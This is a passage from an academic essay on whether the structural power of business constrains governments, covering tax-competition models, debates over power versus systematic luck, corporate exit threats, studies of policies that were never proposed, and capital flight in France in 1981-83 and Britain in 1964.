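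### What loosens the constraint

The small country in the example loses capital because owners can earn 10 per cent anywhere. The owner of an oilfield, by contrast, cannot drill for the same oil in another country. If a well costs 100 and returns 200, and its owner would accept 115, the government can take up to 85 before the owner gives up the project. A government also has less reason to keep taxes low when foreigners own some of the country's land, because part of the tax burden then falls on people outside the country. Wilson doubts that land ownership is spread widely enough for this to cancel the effects of tax competition.

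A country also loses less capital to a tax if it is large relative to the world economy. Suppose the world consists of only two countries like the one in the example, and one of them imposes the 2 per cent tax. The capital that leaves pushes down the return in the other country, and the world return falls from 10 to 9 per cent. As a result, only £1 billion leaves, instead of £2 billion. According to Wilson's survey, large regions therefore tend to set higher taxes than small ones, and the residents of a very small region can be better off with tax competition than without it. In a model by Haufler and Wooton that Wilson also describes, a monopolist choosing between two countries prefers the larger one, because it can sell to more customers without paying transport costs. However, *Tax and the City*, a model of competition between cities and their hinterlands, predicts that taxes in large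 jurisdictions fall more steeply as competition increases, and may end up lower than in small ones.

Firms also need some of what taxes buy. If the small country spent its revenue on ports that raised the yield on all capital by one percentage point, £1 billion would leave instead of £2 billion, and if the ports raised it by two points, none would leave. Zodrow and Mieszkowski rule out returns this high, because otherwise governments would always want to raise the tax. They find that, when governments depend entirely on the capital tax, services for firms are also below the efficient level. Competition can therefore limit these services as well as welfare programmes. Employers may want roads and schools, as they did in the American states before 1935, and still get fewer of them than they would if the states acted together.

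In the model, governments could solve the problem by cooperating, but each would still gain by undercutting the agreed rate. A central government could correct this by subsidizing the revenue that regions raise. Wilson observes that no institution is strong enough to coordinate taxes between countries in this way, and that small countries that benefit from competition have a reason to stay out of any agreement. A partial agreement would leave its members competing with everyone else. Even a worldwide tax could reduce investment if people responded by saving less. The basic model excludes this possibility because it fixes the total amount of capital.

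### The size of the effect

These models show that policy can be constrained without lobbying or threats, and under what conditions. They cannot show how large the constraint is, because that depends on assumed numbers. In the small country, the yield fell by one percentage point for each extra £1 billion of capital. If it had started at 30 per cent and fallen by two points instead, the country would still have £10 billion of capital without the tax. But the same 2 per cent tax would drive out £1 billion instead of £2 billion, and the last pound of revenue would cost residents about £1.13 instead of £1.33.

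Officials' beliefs matter just as much. If the government in the original example wrongly expected to lose twice as much capital for each rise in the tax, it would put the cost of the last pound at £2 and choose a lower rate, even though investors' behaviour was the same. The models normally assume that governments know how investors will respond.

These models also leave out unemployment, which is central to Lindblom's and Block's accounts. Wilson's survey covers only models with full employment, in which a loss of capital lowers wages but puts nobody out of work. Wilson cites Huang's argument that unemployment may give governments a further incentive to compete, since new capital would then also bring jobs. Measuring how much investment governments actually lose, and how far they cut taxes in response, requires data like those Swank (1992) collected from 16 rich democracies in *Politics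 and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*.

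## Whether leverage that nobody intends is a form of power

The owners of capital in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model and the investors in Block's account can affect governments without trying to change policy. Writers on structural power call this effect power, but other theorists object to using the word for an effect that nobody intended.

Suppose a government publishes a bill to raise taxes on company profits. Over the next month, ten thousand investors each sell £1 million of shares because they expect lower returns. They do not know one another, and none is thinking about how ministers will react. Some voted for the government and support the bill. Share prices fall, companies postpone new plants, and ministers withdraw the bill to protect jobs. Theorists of power disagree about whether these investors had power over the government.

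### Power and luck

Max Weber defined power as the chance of carrying out one's own will despite resistance, and Bertrand Russell defined it as the production of intended effects. Lukes and Haglund (2005) observe in *Power and Luck* that many writers since then have assumed that power must be intentional. By Russell's definition, the ten thousand sales were not an exercise of power over the government, because no seller intended to affect the bill. Weber's definition is broader, since people can have the chance to get their way without using it, but they must still have a will that they could carry out.

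People can also get their way without exercising power. The political philosopher Brian Barry called this *luck*, which he defined in a 1980 essay as the probability of getting what you want without trying. He defined *decisiveness* as the increase in that probability if you try. Suppose a trade association can raise the chance that ministers drop a bill from 20 to 60 per cent by campaigning. Its luck is 20 per cent and its decisiveness is 40 percentage points. Now suppose an investor opposes another bill, which has a 90 per cent chance of failing whatever she does. She is more likely than the association to get what she wants, but she has no decisiveness. For Barry, an actor's power depends on how much opposition it could overcome, so a country whose interests happen to match those of the United States is lucky rather than powerful.

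The political scientist Keith Dowding applied this distinction to capitalism. In *Rational Choice and Political Power*, first published in 1991, he defined social power as the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives to bring about an outcome. Some groups regularly get what they want without doing this because of how their society works, which Dowding calls *systematic luck*. It is predictable, so it is more like being born rich than winning a lottery. He argues that capitalists have it because elections and politicians' short time horizons keep any government from moving to a socialist economy.

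Block's investors fit this description well, since they benefit from policies that state managers adopt for their own reasons. In the example, the sales changed the ministers' incentives, but no seller intended this. By Dowding's definitions, the investors who opposed the bill were therefore systematically lucky. Those who supported it were not even lucky, although their sales did just as much to defeat it.

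Dowding allows that capitalists may have some power, since politicians may also hold back for fear that business people would intervene if provoked. He suggests distinguishing power from luck by whether a group can respond when someone challenges its interests. Suppose the ministers bring the bill back and announce that they will accept lower investment. If the investors can organise a campaign or a boycott, they had power in reserve, but if they can only go on selling for private reasons, they were lucky. Further selling might still defeat the bill a second time, however. Dowding's test would then classify the investors as lucky only if a response has to be deliberate, which is the point in dispute.

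### Consumers, voters and investors

In *Capitalists rule ok?*, Barry (2002) rejects what Dowding did with his idea. He argues that anyone who denies that capitalists have power over governments must, for the same reasons, deny that voters have power over governments and that consumers have power over producers. When shoppers switch to another bakery, the first baker has to improve the bread or close, even though the shoppers are not trying to discipline the baker and no single shopper makes a difference.

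Dowding (2003) replied in *Resources, power and systematic luck*, and Barry (2003) responded in *Capitalists Rule. OK?*. Barry points out that Dowding accepts the collective power of voters, which Barry considers the most doubtful of the three cases. He argues that only an arbitrary restriction on the concept of power can exclude capitalists. He defines power as the ability to get people to do what you want, or to refrain from what you do not want, and attributes it to capitalists collectively. On this view, the ten thousand investors had power over the government even though none had any individually.

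Intention could still distinguish voters from investors, since voters are trying to affect who governs, but it would not distinguish investors from consumers, who are usually just trying to buy something. Someone who thinks power requires intention can accept this and treat "consumer power" as a figure of speech. Barry's argument is most effective against people who praise markets for giving power to consumers but deny that investors have any. He dismisses that combination of views as ideology that protects the people who benefit from it.

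Dowding titled a later reply to his critics *Individually lucky, collectively powerful* (2021). Applying that phrase to investors would mean accepting much of Barry's point. In the reply, Dowding also links powerlessness to collective action problems, which arise when a group would gain by acting together but each member would rather leave the effort to others. The investors in the example did not face this problem, because each of them gained individually by selling.

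### Power without intention

Lukes and Haglund reject the idea that power must be intentional. They suggest that investors exercise power when their decisions put people they do not know out of work, just as officials do when they follow a routine procedure without foreseeing its consequences. They also argue that a failure to act can be an exercise of power if acting was feasible and others could hold the agent responsible for not doing so. Their example is the United States under George W. Bush, which showed its power by declining to ratify the Kyoto agreement on climate change. Lukes restated this position in 2021, adding that power relations can persist across generations without anyone giving them much thought.

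They also define power by people's interests rather than their wants, which accounts for the investors who supported the bill. These investors did not get the law they wanted, but its withdrawal kept the tax on their remaining shares low.

On this view the investors had power, since their ordinary business constrained the ministers. But Lukes and Haglund define the powerful as both capable of affecting other people's interests and responsible for doing so, and the second condition is difficult to apply here. Each seller accounted for 0.01 per cent of the £10 billion sold, and the ministers would have withdrawn the bill even if she had not sold. It is hard to identify a seller who could have changed the outcome or was responsible for it.

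Lukes and Haglund's argument is stronger over a longer period. Investors can sell freely and move the proceeds abroad because governments have allowed them to. Lukes and Haglund cite the Scandinavian countries, whose social democratic histories produced a different distribution of income and welfare, as evidence that political choices affect how much power capitalists have. An investor's position on the day of a sale is partly the result of decades of legislation, even though it may look like luck. Their objection that luck explains nothing is less convincing, because Dowding explains capitalists' success through elections and time horizons, and his explanation would hold without the word "luck".

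Hindmoor and McGeechan (2013) challenge Dowding in a similar way in the subtitle of *Luck, Systematic Luck and Business Power*, where they ask whether business owes everything to luck or is "trying hard to get what it wants without trying". The second possibility would weaken the case for luck. If banks had lobbied for years to end controls on capital, investors who later sold without a thought for politics would benefit from an advantage that somebody had deliberately built. Power would still be linked to intention, but the intention would have come earlier. Whether this argument applies to a particular country depends on who pressed for the rules that now benefit investors.

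Hindmoor's later work gives intention a larger role. Bell and Hindmoor (2024), in *Business Politics is Usually About Attempts to Exert Influence Rather Than Power*, argue that structural power does not work automatically. Business has to convince a government that it will disinvest, and the government has to decide whether to believe it and whether jobs would really be lost. They use "influence" more narrowly than most writers, for persuasion without threats by someone who sincerely believes the reasons given, so they count a company that will use any argument it thinks might work as exercising power.

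Their evidence comes from 25 interviews in 2021 with people who handle government relations for large Australian companies. These lobbyists said they relied on trust and arguments about the public interest, and they resisted the idea that business habitually has power over government. They have an obvious reason to say so. They would also have no part in a case like that of the ten thousand investors, where ministers react to falling prices without anyone trying to persuade them. The interviews are therefore better evidence about lobbying than about automatic power. Kalaitzake has defended the idea of automatic power against this whole line of argument.

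### Dependence on another's will

Republican political philosophy, which is unrelated to the US Republican Party, offers a test that does not depend on what anyone intends or does. It holds that people are unfree if they live at the mercy of someone else's will, so a slave is unfree even if the master is kind. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of this view, calls the condition *domination*. Power to interfere in others' choices amounts to domination unless they can effectively control how it is used.

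A company that owns a town's only factory and could close it at will may therefore dominate the town council, even if its managers have never thought about the council. The ten thousand investors are a harder case. No single investor could affect the government, and the investors had no common will that it could be subject to. On a strict reading this is not domination, although the ministers depended on decisions they could not control. A republican could say that such dependence is enough for domination, but would then have to explain why the weather does not dominate a government that depends on the harvest. One possible answer is that the law could restrain investors' decisions but not the weather.

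Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen (2023), in *Wealth and Power*, describe a common assumption in the city republics of Greece, Rome and medieval Italy that political power could stay dispersed only if wealth was dispersed too. Some cities redistributed land or restricted its sale for this reason. Ten thousand investors with equal holdings come close to that ideal, yet the bill still fails. If they had all entrusted their money to one fund manager who could sell everything in an afternoon, the government would be subject to one person's will, and even a strict republican could call that domination, although the amount sold and its effect on jobs might be exactly the same.

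### What the label changes

Whether the investors were powerful or lucky makes no difference to the ministers in the example, because they expect the same job losses either way. The name given to the result also doesn't affect whether the five steps of Lindblom and Block's argument hold. This is still true if some of the sellers are AI systems, whereas applying Russell's definition would first require deciding whether such systems have intentions.

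The label matters more when people look for remedies. People who think of power as deliberate tend to propose limits on donations, registers of lobbyists and penalties for threats. None of these would have stopped the ten thousand sales. To withstand such sales, a government would have to change the investors' situation, for example by agreeing on taxes with other countries or restricting the movement of capital.

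Lukes and Haglund fear that talk of luck discourages this kind of reform, because it makes inequality look like fate. But it need not discourage reform. Most people would call a large inheritance lucky, and many of them would also tax it. Dowding is concerned about what he calls the *blame fallacy*, the belief that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. A government can avoid that mistake and still decide that the rules favour investors too much.

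The label also affects how researchers classify cases. If a tax never reaches the agenda because officials expect investors to leave, Lukes would count this nondecision as evidence of power. Dowding would ask whether investors had acted deliberately, or could have. They could agree on every fact and still report different amounts of business power, so a count of such cases means little unless readers know which definition of power it uses.

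### When a threat to leave distorts democracy

Companies can also be blamed for how they use their position, whether or not that position counts as power. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argued in 2010 that companies have a duty to cooperate with aims that citizens have chosen democratically. Suppose a legislature raises the minimum wage, hoping to increase low incomes without losing jobs, and a company responds by firing its lowest-paid workers. Or suppose the legislature limits carbon emissions and a company moves its factory to a country with weaker rules. In Christiano's view, a company that knowingly undermines the aim fails to respect the democratic process, and it violates political equality by having a say over the outcome that ordinary citizens lack. This can be true even if the company wants only to maximise profit and not to change the policy.

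Jayaram and Sridharan (2023), in *Here, there, or Delaware?*, find Christiano's account too broad. They imagine a factory whose workers vote to relocate to a state where living is cheaper. The owner agrees for their sake, knowing that the old location will lose jobs and tax revenue. Governments always want to keep jobs and revenue, so on the account almost any closure would undermine a democratic aim. They also find the account too narrow, because it depends on what a company knows and on what happens afterwards. A company that blocks an environmental law because it has misjudged its own interests has still interfered with democracy. A company has also interfered if its threat frightens legislators into a tax cut that citizens then unexpectedly manage to stop.

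Jayaram and Sridharan argue that the wrong lies in the reasons a company gives the public. They borrow the philosopher G. A. Cohen's example of a kidnapper who tells parents that they should pay because otherwise they will not get their child back. The statement is true, but only because the kidnapper has made it true. They call this a *created* reason. A bystander who passes on the same information gives the parents a *natural* reason. Likewise, a company that warns that a policy will lead to job losses may be reporting a consequence of the policy, or it may be choosing to cut jobs if the policy passes, in order to defeat it.

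Jayaram and Sridharan suggest asking whether the company would still give the same reason if it did not oppose the policy. A shopkeeper who supports a higher minimum wage but would have to lay off staff gives a natural reason. In 2016 the head of Salesforce, a software company, said the company might reduce its investments in Georgia if the state let people refuse service to gay and transgender customers on religious grounds. Salesforce would not have considered this if it had not objected to the bill, so it created the reason. Jayaram and Sridharan count the threat as a distortion of democracy even though many people welcomed the governor's veto. They make an exception for threats that protect democracy, such as a company's threat to leave a country whose leaders are replacing its democratic institutions with autocratic ones.

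The test is harder to apply to taxes. In 2018 Amazon threatened to halt its expansion in Seattle, and with it 7,000 prospective jobs, over a tax on large employers to fund help for homeless people. The city council repealed the tax. Amazon would have had to pay the tax, which could explain both its opposition and its reason to build elsewhere. To know whether that reason was natural, the council would have needed to know whether the tax alone made the expansion unprofitable, which Amazon was much better placed to judge.

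Offers can create reasons too. When Amazon invited bids for a second headquarters in 2017, 238 cities responded, and Newark's offer included incentives worth an estimated $7 billion. If Amazon had already chosen its location, as some critics suspected, it would have given cities a reason to grant concessions that had no bearing on where it would go.

By this standard, the ten thousand investors did nothing wrong. They sold because the bill would lower their returns, and even its supporters sold. Christiano's principle is stricter and could condemn the sellers who knew they were helping to defeat the bill, although each contributed almost nothing. Jayaram and Sridharan allow that he may be right that unintended effects are a problem, but they regard it as a different problem from the one in their cases. If every company followed their rule and never created a reason, the mechanism that Lindblom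 and Block described would still work.

A company can also give officials a reason to avoid a policy without saying anything. If it left every city that passed a certain law, officials elsewhere would soon notice the pattern and adjust to it. Jayaram and Sridharan think this form may have the greatest effect, since officials could come to fear punishment for any policy that business dislikes. To an official, it would look much like the natural case, because investment falls after a certain kind of law in both. Telling them apart requires knowing why each company left, and a company that left to punish a city would probably say that its costs had risen.

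## Studies of policies that were never proposed

If officials drop a policy before anyone else hears of it, there is no bill or vote to study, and often no lobbying. Political scientists have argued since the early 1960s about whether anyone can study such cases. Much of the argument concerned American cities, which are useful because there are so many to compare, and an issue that never comes up in one may have come up in a neighboring city.

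### Anticipated reactions in New Haven

In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the underlying problem the "rule of anticipated reactions". Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, illustrate it with a president who sends Congress only those bills that most members are likely to accept. Every bill passes, so the president appears to control Congress while actually adjusting to it. They also describe "misanticipated reactions", in which someone gives way and then finds that the other side wanted something different or never intended to punish a refusal. A mayor would make this mistake by abandoning a smoke ordinance to keep an employer that would have stayed anyway.

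Bachrach and Baratz's *Two Faces of Power* (1962) criticised pluralist research, including Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl had examined decisions on redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and found that different people prevailed in each. Bachrach and Baratz agreed that taking part in decisions is one face of power, but argued that people also exercise power when they sustain values and procedures that keep an issue from becoming public. A group may dominate this way without knowing it, because nobody has seriously challenged its position.

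One dispute concerned the Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent residents that advised Mayor Richard Lee on redevelopment. The commission neither proposed nor vetoed anything, which Dahl took as a sign that it had little power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that Lee might have proposed only what he knew the commission would accept. Wolfinger (1971), who had watched Lee and his staff at work, rejected this reading in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*. He thought the mayor had won the commission over and used it for his own purposes. Lee had not been timid about redevelopment either. By 1966 the city's programme came to about $790 per resident, against an average of $54 for all cities.

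But a mayor can be bold about redevelopment, which many businesses stand to gain from, and still be cautious about taxes. Dahl reported that New Haven's leading business owners mainly opposed tax increases, and that mayors appointed business people to the city's Board of Finance to create confidence in their financial policies. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that he had not examined the board's decisions or their effect on the schools. If New Haven's officials were holding back for fear of business, the evidence is more likely to be in the city's budget than in its redevelopment plans.

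### Air pollution in Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the best-known attempt to study a nondecision directly. Crenson asked why dirty air had not become a political issue in many American cities. According to Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (2021), he first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could fully explain the differences between cities. He then compared East Chicago and Gary, two neighbouring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

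Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, U.S. Steel, which had built the city. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it passed its air pollution ordinance. Crenson argues that for a long time U.S. Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep anyone in Gary from raising the issue. When activists did raise it, the company's executives agreed that air pollution was terrible but did nothing to support or oppose a remedy. One activist later thought that an open fight might have achieved something. The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to act, and Crenson concludes that U.S. Steel influenced the content of Gary's ordinance without taking any action on it.

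Gary's delay is better evidence for the power of one large company than for Block's theory, which concerns the combined effect of many separate investment decisions. Gary differed from East Chicago in having a single dominant employer. If a general fear of falling investment had been enough to stop officials, it should also have stopped them in East Chicago, which had a steel industry and passed an ordinance that applied to steelmakers.

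The two cities also differed in their party politics, which could explain the delay instead. Crenson's wider survey, based on interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, helps to separate the two explanations. Strong party organisations tended to hold the pollution issue back, since clean air benefits everybody a little and gives a party no favours to hand out. Where industry had a reputation for power, however, a strong party made the issue more likely to arise. Crenson's explanation is that the party wanted to bargain for industry's influence. By that pattern, Gary's party should have brought the issue forward sooner, so U.S. Steel is the more likely cause of the delay.

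The survey also found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where it stayed silent about dirty air. These results do not separate structural from instrumental power, since industry's reputation among local leaders could come from its jobs, its donations or its past victories at city hall. Cities concerned with business and industrial development also tended to ignore dirty air, which is closer to Lindblom's argument. Fear of losing investment would explain this, but a city that badly needs jobs may also have little attention left for anything else.

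In 1969, however, Carl Weigand, an air pollution official in the area, complained that a company sometimes only had to call a councilman or city hall and mention that it could move an operation. The rules then went unenforced, according to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018). Such a call is an exit threat, but it may leave no trace in the council's minutes, so a researcher who relied on them could easily mistake strategic power for automatic power.

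### The objection that nobody can observe a nondecision

Nelson Polsby, another pluralist, had argued in 1963 that research on "non-events" could not work. For every event, countless other things could have happened, and someone has to choose which of them matter. Polsby was willing to count outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted but did not get, though he thought Dahl's methods would usually find these if people had openly pursued them. He refused to count outcomes that only an outside observer considered important.

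Suppose a researcher has a theory of what people would demand if nobody interfered with them, and they do not demand it. Wolfinger, whom Lukes also quotes, saw no way to tell whether someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong.

Wolfinger also complained that the concept had become too loose. In a 1970 book on Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz defined a nondecision so broadly that, in his view, a decision-maker seemed to make one with every victory. They even counted a business association's support for racial integration as a nondecision, arguing that it helped to divide the city's black residents.

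Business leaders can also hold back because they anticipate how others will react. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle in which most of the city's leading business figures favoured a "right-to-work" law, which would have weakened unions, but were afraid to support it publicly. The proposal failed. He also describes a village board that adopted popular measures so that the people who supported them would not run candidates against it. So a researcher who learns that an official held back still has to find out whose reaction the official feared.

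Governments can also fail to act for reasons that have little to do with how anyone might react. *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio* (Szymanski 2025) compares the two heavily industrialised states between 1954 and 1970. Both worried about keeping their economies competitive, yet New Jersey built a much stronger system of pollution control, while Ohio, an early pioneer, fell behind. Szymanski examines how the legacy of earlier institutions shaped the politics of each state's agencies. The shared worry about competitiveness cannot by itself explain the gap between the states, although it may have kept both from going further.

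### Looking for the missing proposals

Lukes replies to Polsby and Wolfinger that something can exist even if it is hard to observe. In his view, a researcher has to show that people would otherwise have acted differently and how the powerful party prevented it. He thinks Crenson's study of Gary shows both. People would presumably rather not be poisoned, and the residents of a similar city next door had chosen cleaner air.

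Lukes makes this argument on the condition that controlling pollution would not have increased unemployment. This excludes the cases that matter most to Lindblom and Block. Many people in Gary might have preferred smoke to clean air if they had expected pollution controls to eliminate their jobs at the mill. To test for structural power, a researcher needs to know what officials would have done if they had been confident that investment would not fall.

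One way to study policies that were never proposed is to compare similar places that differ in how much they depend on investment that could leave. Another is to ask officials. Bachrach and Baratz doubted that direct questions would help, because people may be unaware of what they have ruled out or may want to conceal it. But they also argue that a threat succeeds only if the person threatened knows what the other side wants, regards the penalty as a loss, minds that loss more than giving up the policy, and believes the other side would carry out the threat. An interviewer can therefore ask more specific questions, about each of these conditions in relation to a particular proposal.

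Researchers have also used interviews to study "regulatory chill". Many investment treaties let foreign investors claim compensation from a government before an arbitration panel, and officials may drop a measure because they fear a claim. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed 51 policy insiders, most of them current or former officials, primarily about Ontario (IISD, *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, 2017). In a chapter with the same title, Scott and Van Harten (2017) report that possible claims put pressure on decisions by creating financial and political risks for the government and career risks for individual officials. A strong political commitment to a measure could overcome that pressure.

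By contrast, *Do international trade and investment agreements generate regulatory chill*, a study of food and alcohol policy in South Africa, cites 2014 research by Côté that found little chill among Canadian regulators of health, safety and the environment. Côté also interviewed tobacco regulators from 11 countries and surveyed regulators from 28, with similar results. The two projects may have reached different results because they questioned officials in different jobs. Fear of disinvestment is probably even harder to study. Government lawyers can check a proposal against a treaty and record their findings, but a minister's sense that investors would dislike a tax may never be written down.

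Abandoned drafts offer firmer evidence when they survive. In the 1990s Canada dropped a plan for plain cigarette packets after the tobacco industry threatened a claim under the North American trade agreement. New Zealand delayed a similar bill in 2014, partly because of such threats, according to *International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions*, a review of research on health policy. Australia and Uruguay went ahead despite threats and then claims. However, researchers know about these plans because the governments had already made them public. A collection of abandoned drafts will contain too many plans that were dropped late and too few ideas that officials dismissed quickly.

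Lukes also recommends watching what people do when those in power relax their control, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968. For business power, the equivalent is a time when officials have less reason to fear losing investment. This may have happened in Gary when the state and federal governments threatened to act. If a rule is going to apply across Indiana, a company gains less by moving to another city in the state, so a city has less to lose by acting. That could explain why Gary acted when it did, but its officials may also have wanted to pass their own ordinance before someone else imposed a stricter one.

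### When firms shape what officials believe

Officials may not want to propose a tax in the first place, because they have come to agree with the firms that would pay it. In *Beyond formal politics*, Heinrich (2024) calls firms' ability to bring about such agreement *epistemic business power*. Firms exercise it when their public communication influences what policymakers, voters, journalists and experts see as problems and as legitimate solutions. They can also influence what policymakers think these other groups believe. Such communication can affect whether anyone thinks of writing a bill, whereas lobbyists usually try to change a particular one.

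Heinrich's main example is BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, with almost $10 trillion under management. Much of this money is in funds that track a share index and sell a company's shares only when the index changes, so BlackRock cannot easily threaten to sell in response to a policy. It also lobbies far less than Fidelity does in the United States or Allianz in Germany. But it publicly argues that countries need private finance to build infrastructure and reduce carbon emissions. Drawing on BlackRock's communications, press coverage and interviews with experts, Heinrich concludes that the company's size wins it attention and gives its arguments authority. The study does not try to isolate a causal effect, so it cannot show that any government refrained from making a policy because of what BlackRock said.

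Firms cannot persuade people of just anything. After the financial crisis, British banks could not get their account of events accepted because it clashed too obviously with what had happened, and policymakers then adopted stricter rules.

If a finance ministry has never proposed a tax on share trading, its officials may want the tax but expect trading to move abroad, or they may have accepted the industry's view that such taxes are a mistake. One way to tell is to ask whether they would introduce the tax if every other country did so at the same time. Only officials who are worried about trading moving abroad should say yes. Their past actions are better evidence than their answers. For example, a ministry that has repeatedly sought an international agreement on the tax probably wants it.

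The ministry's files may also show where its beliefs came from. If its own economists predicted a loss of trading before the industry began to campaign, the campaign did not create the worry. If the only estimate on file comes from a bank's report, persuasion is more plausible. Researchers could also compare taxes on different activities. Governments that fear exit should spare activities that can easily move, while persuasion could lead them to spare immobile ones too.

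These tests work badly when a business campaign has created the fear of exit, as Fairfield's work on Latin America suggests it can. It then helps to check whether the fear is realistic. If other countries have introduced the tax and kept their trading, but officials still expect to lose theirs, the fear may come more from the campaign than from the economic risk, although officials can also be too cautious without any influence from business.

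Comparing firms is also difficult because those whose departure would do the most damage tend to get the most press attention. BlackRock helps separate the two because it has a large audience but cannot easily sell. It could be compared with foreign lenders who never speak in public but could sell a government's debt within a day. If officials changed their plans for such lenders and ignored firms like BlackRock, fear of exit would be the better explanation.

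## Historical cases of capital flight and investment strikes

Officials who drop a plan early never find out whether investors would really have left. Some governments went ahead, and in their cases researchers can look at how much money moved and what ministers did about it. To support Lindblom and Block's argument, a case of this kind has to meet four conditions:

- The government had a programme with stated aims, so that a change of course is visible.
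- Someone measured the outflow of money or the fall in investment.
- There is evidence that officials changed course because of it.
- Other causes, such as a trade deficit or a world recession, do not explain the change equally well.

Most of the famous cases run into trouble with the last condition.

### France, 1981–83

François Mitterrand won the French presidency on 10 May 1981 on a platform of 110 proposals. The new government raised the minimum wage and social benefits, gave workers a fifth week of paid holiday, and nationalised major banks and industrial companies. Citéco's *France’s left-wing economic policy and the subsequent austerity turn* says Mitterrand wanted to break away from capitalism and was backed by an alliance that included the Communist Party.

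France belonged to the European Monetary System (EMS), which kept its members' exchange rates within narrow limits. When people sold francs in large amounts, the Bank of France had to buy them with its reserves of foreign currency. The selling began the day after Mitterrand's election. Allemand (2013), in *Le couple Mitterrand-Kohl*, reports that the Bank spent $5 billion, a third of its reserves, and raised its discount rate to a record 18 per cent. Mitterrand did not take office until 21 May, so investors were reacting to policies they expected, much like the owners in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model who learn of a tax in advance.

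The $5 billion was roughly equal to France's trade deficit for all of 1981, so a few days of imports cannot account for it. This was the clearest case of capital flight in the episode, but it did not stop the programme. The new government refused to devalue the franc and increased public spending as planned.

The increase was modest. Eloire (2020), in *France's 1983 "turn toward austerity" as a regulatory process*, puts it at 1.7 per cent of GDP, and Fulla (2023), in *The Neoliberal Turn that Never Was*, at 1 per cent. Both figures are smaller than the stimulus of Jacques Chirac's conservative government in 1975. But the French economy was growing while West Germany's stagnated, so French households bought more foreign goods, while foreign purchases of French goods did not rise as much. The trade deficit rose from 0.8 per cent of GDP in 1981 to 2.1 per cent in 1982. Prices were also rising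 by almost 12 per cent a year, which made French goods less competitive at a fixed exchange rate.

The French government retreated in stages. Each time it devalued the franc, West Germany raised the value of the mark, and France tightened its domestic policies.

| Date | Devaluation of the franc | Revaluation of the mark | Measures in France |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1981 | 3% | 5.5% | Freeze on 15 billion francs of spending |
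| June 1982 | 5.75% | 4.25% | Freeze on prices and most wages; ceiling on the 1983 budget deficit |
| March 1983 | 2.5% | 5.5% | Cut of 65 billion francs in domestic demand |

Defending the franc between devaluations was expensive. The Spectator (1982) reported an estimate that trying to avoid the June devaluation had used up nearly half of France's reserves. In March 1983 the left did badly in local elections, and Helmut Kohl's victory in Germany pushed up the mark. Allemand puts the cost of supporting the franc in the week of 3 March at 23 billion francs.

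Mitterrand now had to choose between leaving the EMS, which would have let the franc fall and might have saved the expansion, and staying in with another devaluation and more austerity. Hubert Védrine, then his diplomatic adviser, later quoted a written warning that another adviser, Élisabeth Guigou, gave the president on 21 February (Védrine, 1996, *Les mondes de François Mitterrand*). France had borrowed 90 billion francs in 1982, she wrote, and could borrow no more abroad without conditions. If the franc left the EMS, she warned, France would have to ask its European partners or the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for a loan before the end of the year, and the lenders would impose a recovery plan. Mitterrand decided to keep the franc in the EMS.

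### Flight from the franc or too many imports

France had a public programme and large measured outflows, and Guigou's memo is the kind of evidence that links those outflows to a decision. It is harder to say how much of the pressure came from investors.

Védrine equates the 65 billion francs cut in March 1983 with 2 per cent of national output, which implies that the 1982 trade deficit, at 2.1 per cent, was roughly 70 billion francs. That was about three-quarters of what France borrowed that year. A country that buys more abroad than it sells needs foreign currency even if no investor moves money out. Some people may also have sold francs for reasons unrelated to socialism. French prices were rising faster than German ones, so another devaluation was likely, and anyone who sold francs before it could buy them back more cheaply afterwards.

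Chirac's stimulus is a useful comparison because investors had no reason to fear that a conservative government would nationalise their companies. France left the predecessor of the EMS in March 1976, months after the stimulus, and Raymond Barre, the next prime minister, introduced austerity that autumn. A French government of either party would probably have struggled to expand faster than its neighbours while keeping a fixed exchange rate.

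Historians disagree about how sharply policy changed in March 1983. Fulla describes a gradual shift that began in late 1981. On the day Mitterrand took office, the finance ministry's head of forecasting warned Jacques Delors, the incoming minister, that the usual tools could do little to reduce unemployment. Warlouzet, in *The spectre of the 1983 French financial crisis*, uses German and British archives to argue that March 1983 was a turning point, brought on by fear of a financial crisis and of the IMF. Mitterrand also had a political reason to stay in the EMS. Lionel Jospin, then leader of the Socialist Party, later said that the president doubted that leaving would work and wanted to pursue a major European policy.

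Eloire identified 34 people who took part in the argument inside the government and traced their positions through archives and memoirs. In 1981, 14 of them favoured stimulus, 6 favoured austerity, and the rest had no known position. By 1983, 9 favoured stimulus and 21 favoured austerity. None of the 34 led an employers' association or a union. One of the few businessmen among them, Jean Riboud of the oil services company Schlumberger, wanted France to leave the EMS to free French firms from its constraints. Business lobbying is therefore a poor explanation for the decision, although Eloire finds that officials with elite state training were more inclined to austerity from the start.

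These officials worried that a growing trade deficit would set off more selling of the franc than the Bank could handle. Eloire doubts the fear was justified, because the devaluations had temporarily enlarged the deficit and trade was nearly back in balance in 1983. But austerity reduces imports, so the improvement in 1983 is weak evidence that France could have done without austerity.

The officials mainly feared running out of foreign currency, whereas Lindblom's essay emphasised firms that cancel investment and cut jobs. The effect on policy was correspondingly narrow. Austerity ended the expansion of demand, but the banks and industrial companies remained in public ownership for the time being, and later governments increased some social benefits for people who had lost their jobs.

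### Wilson and the Bank of England

Harold Wilson's Labour government faced heavy selling of sterling when it took office in Britain in October 1964 with plans for more welfare and public investment. Many traders sold because they assumed that Wilson would have to devalue. Newton (2007), in *The two sterling crises of 1964 and the decision not to devalue*, describes a forecast deficit of £800 million on the current account (mainly trade), almost twice what people had expected. Statisticians have since revised the deficit to £376 million, so the alarm rested partly on an overestimate.

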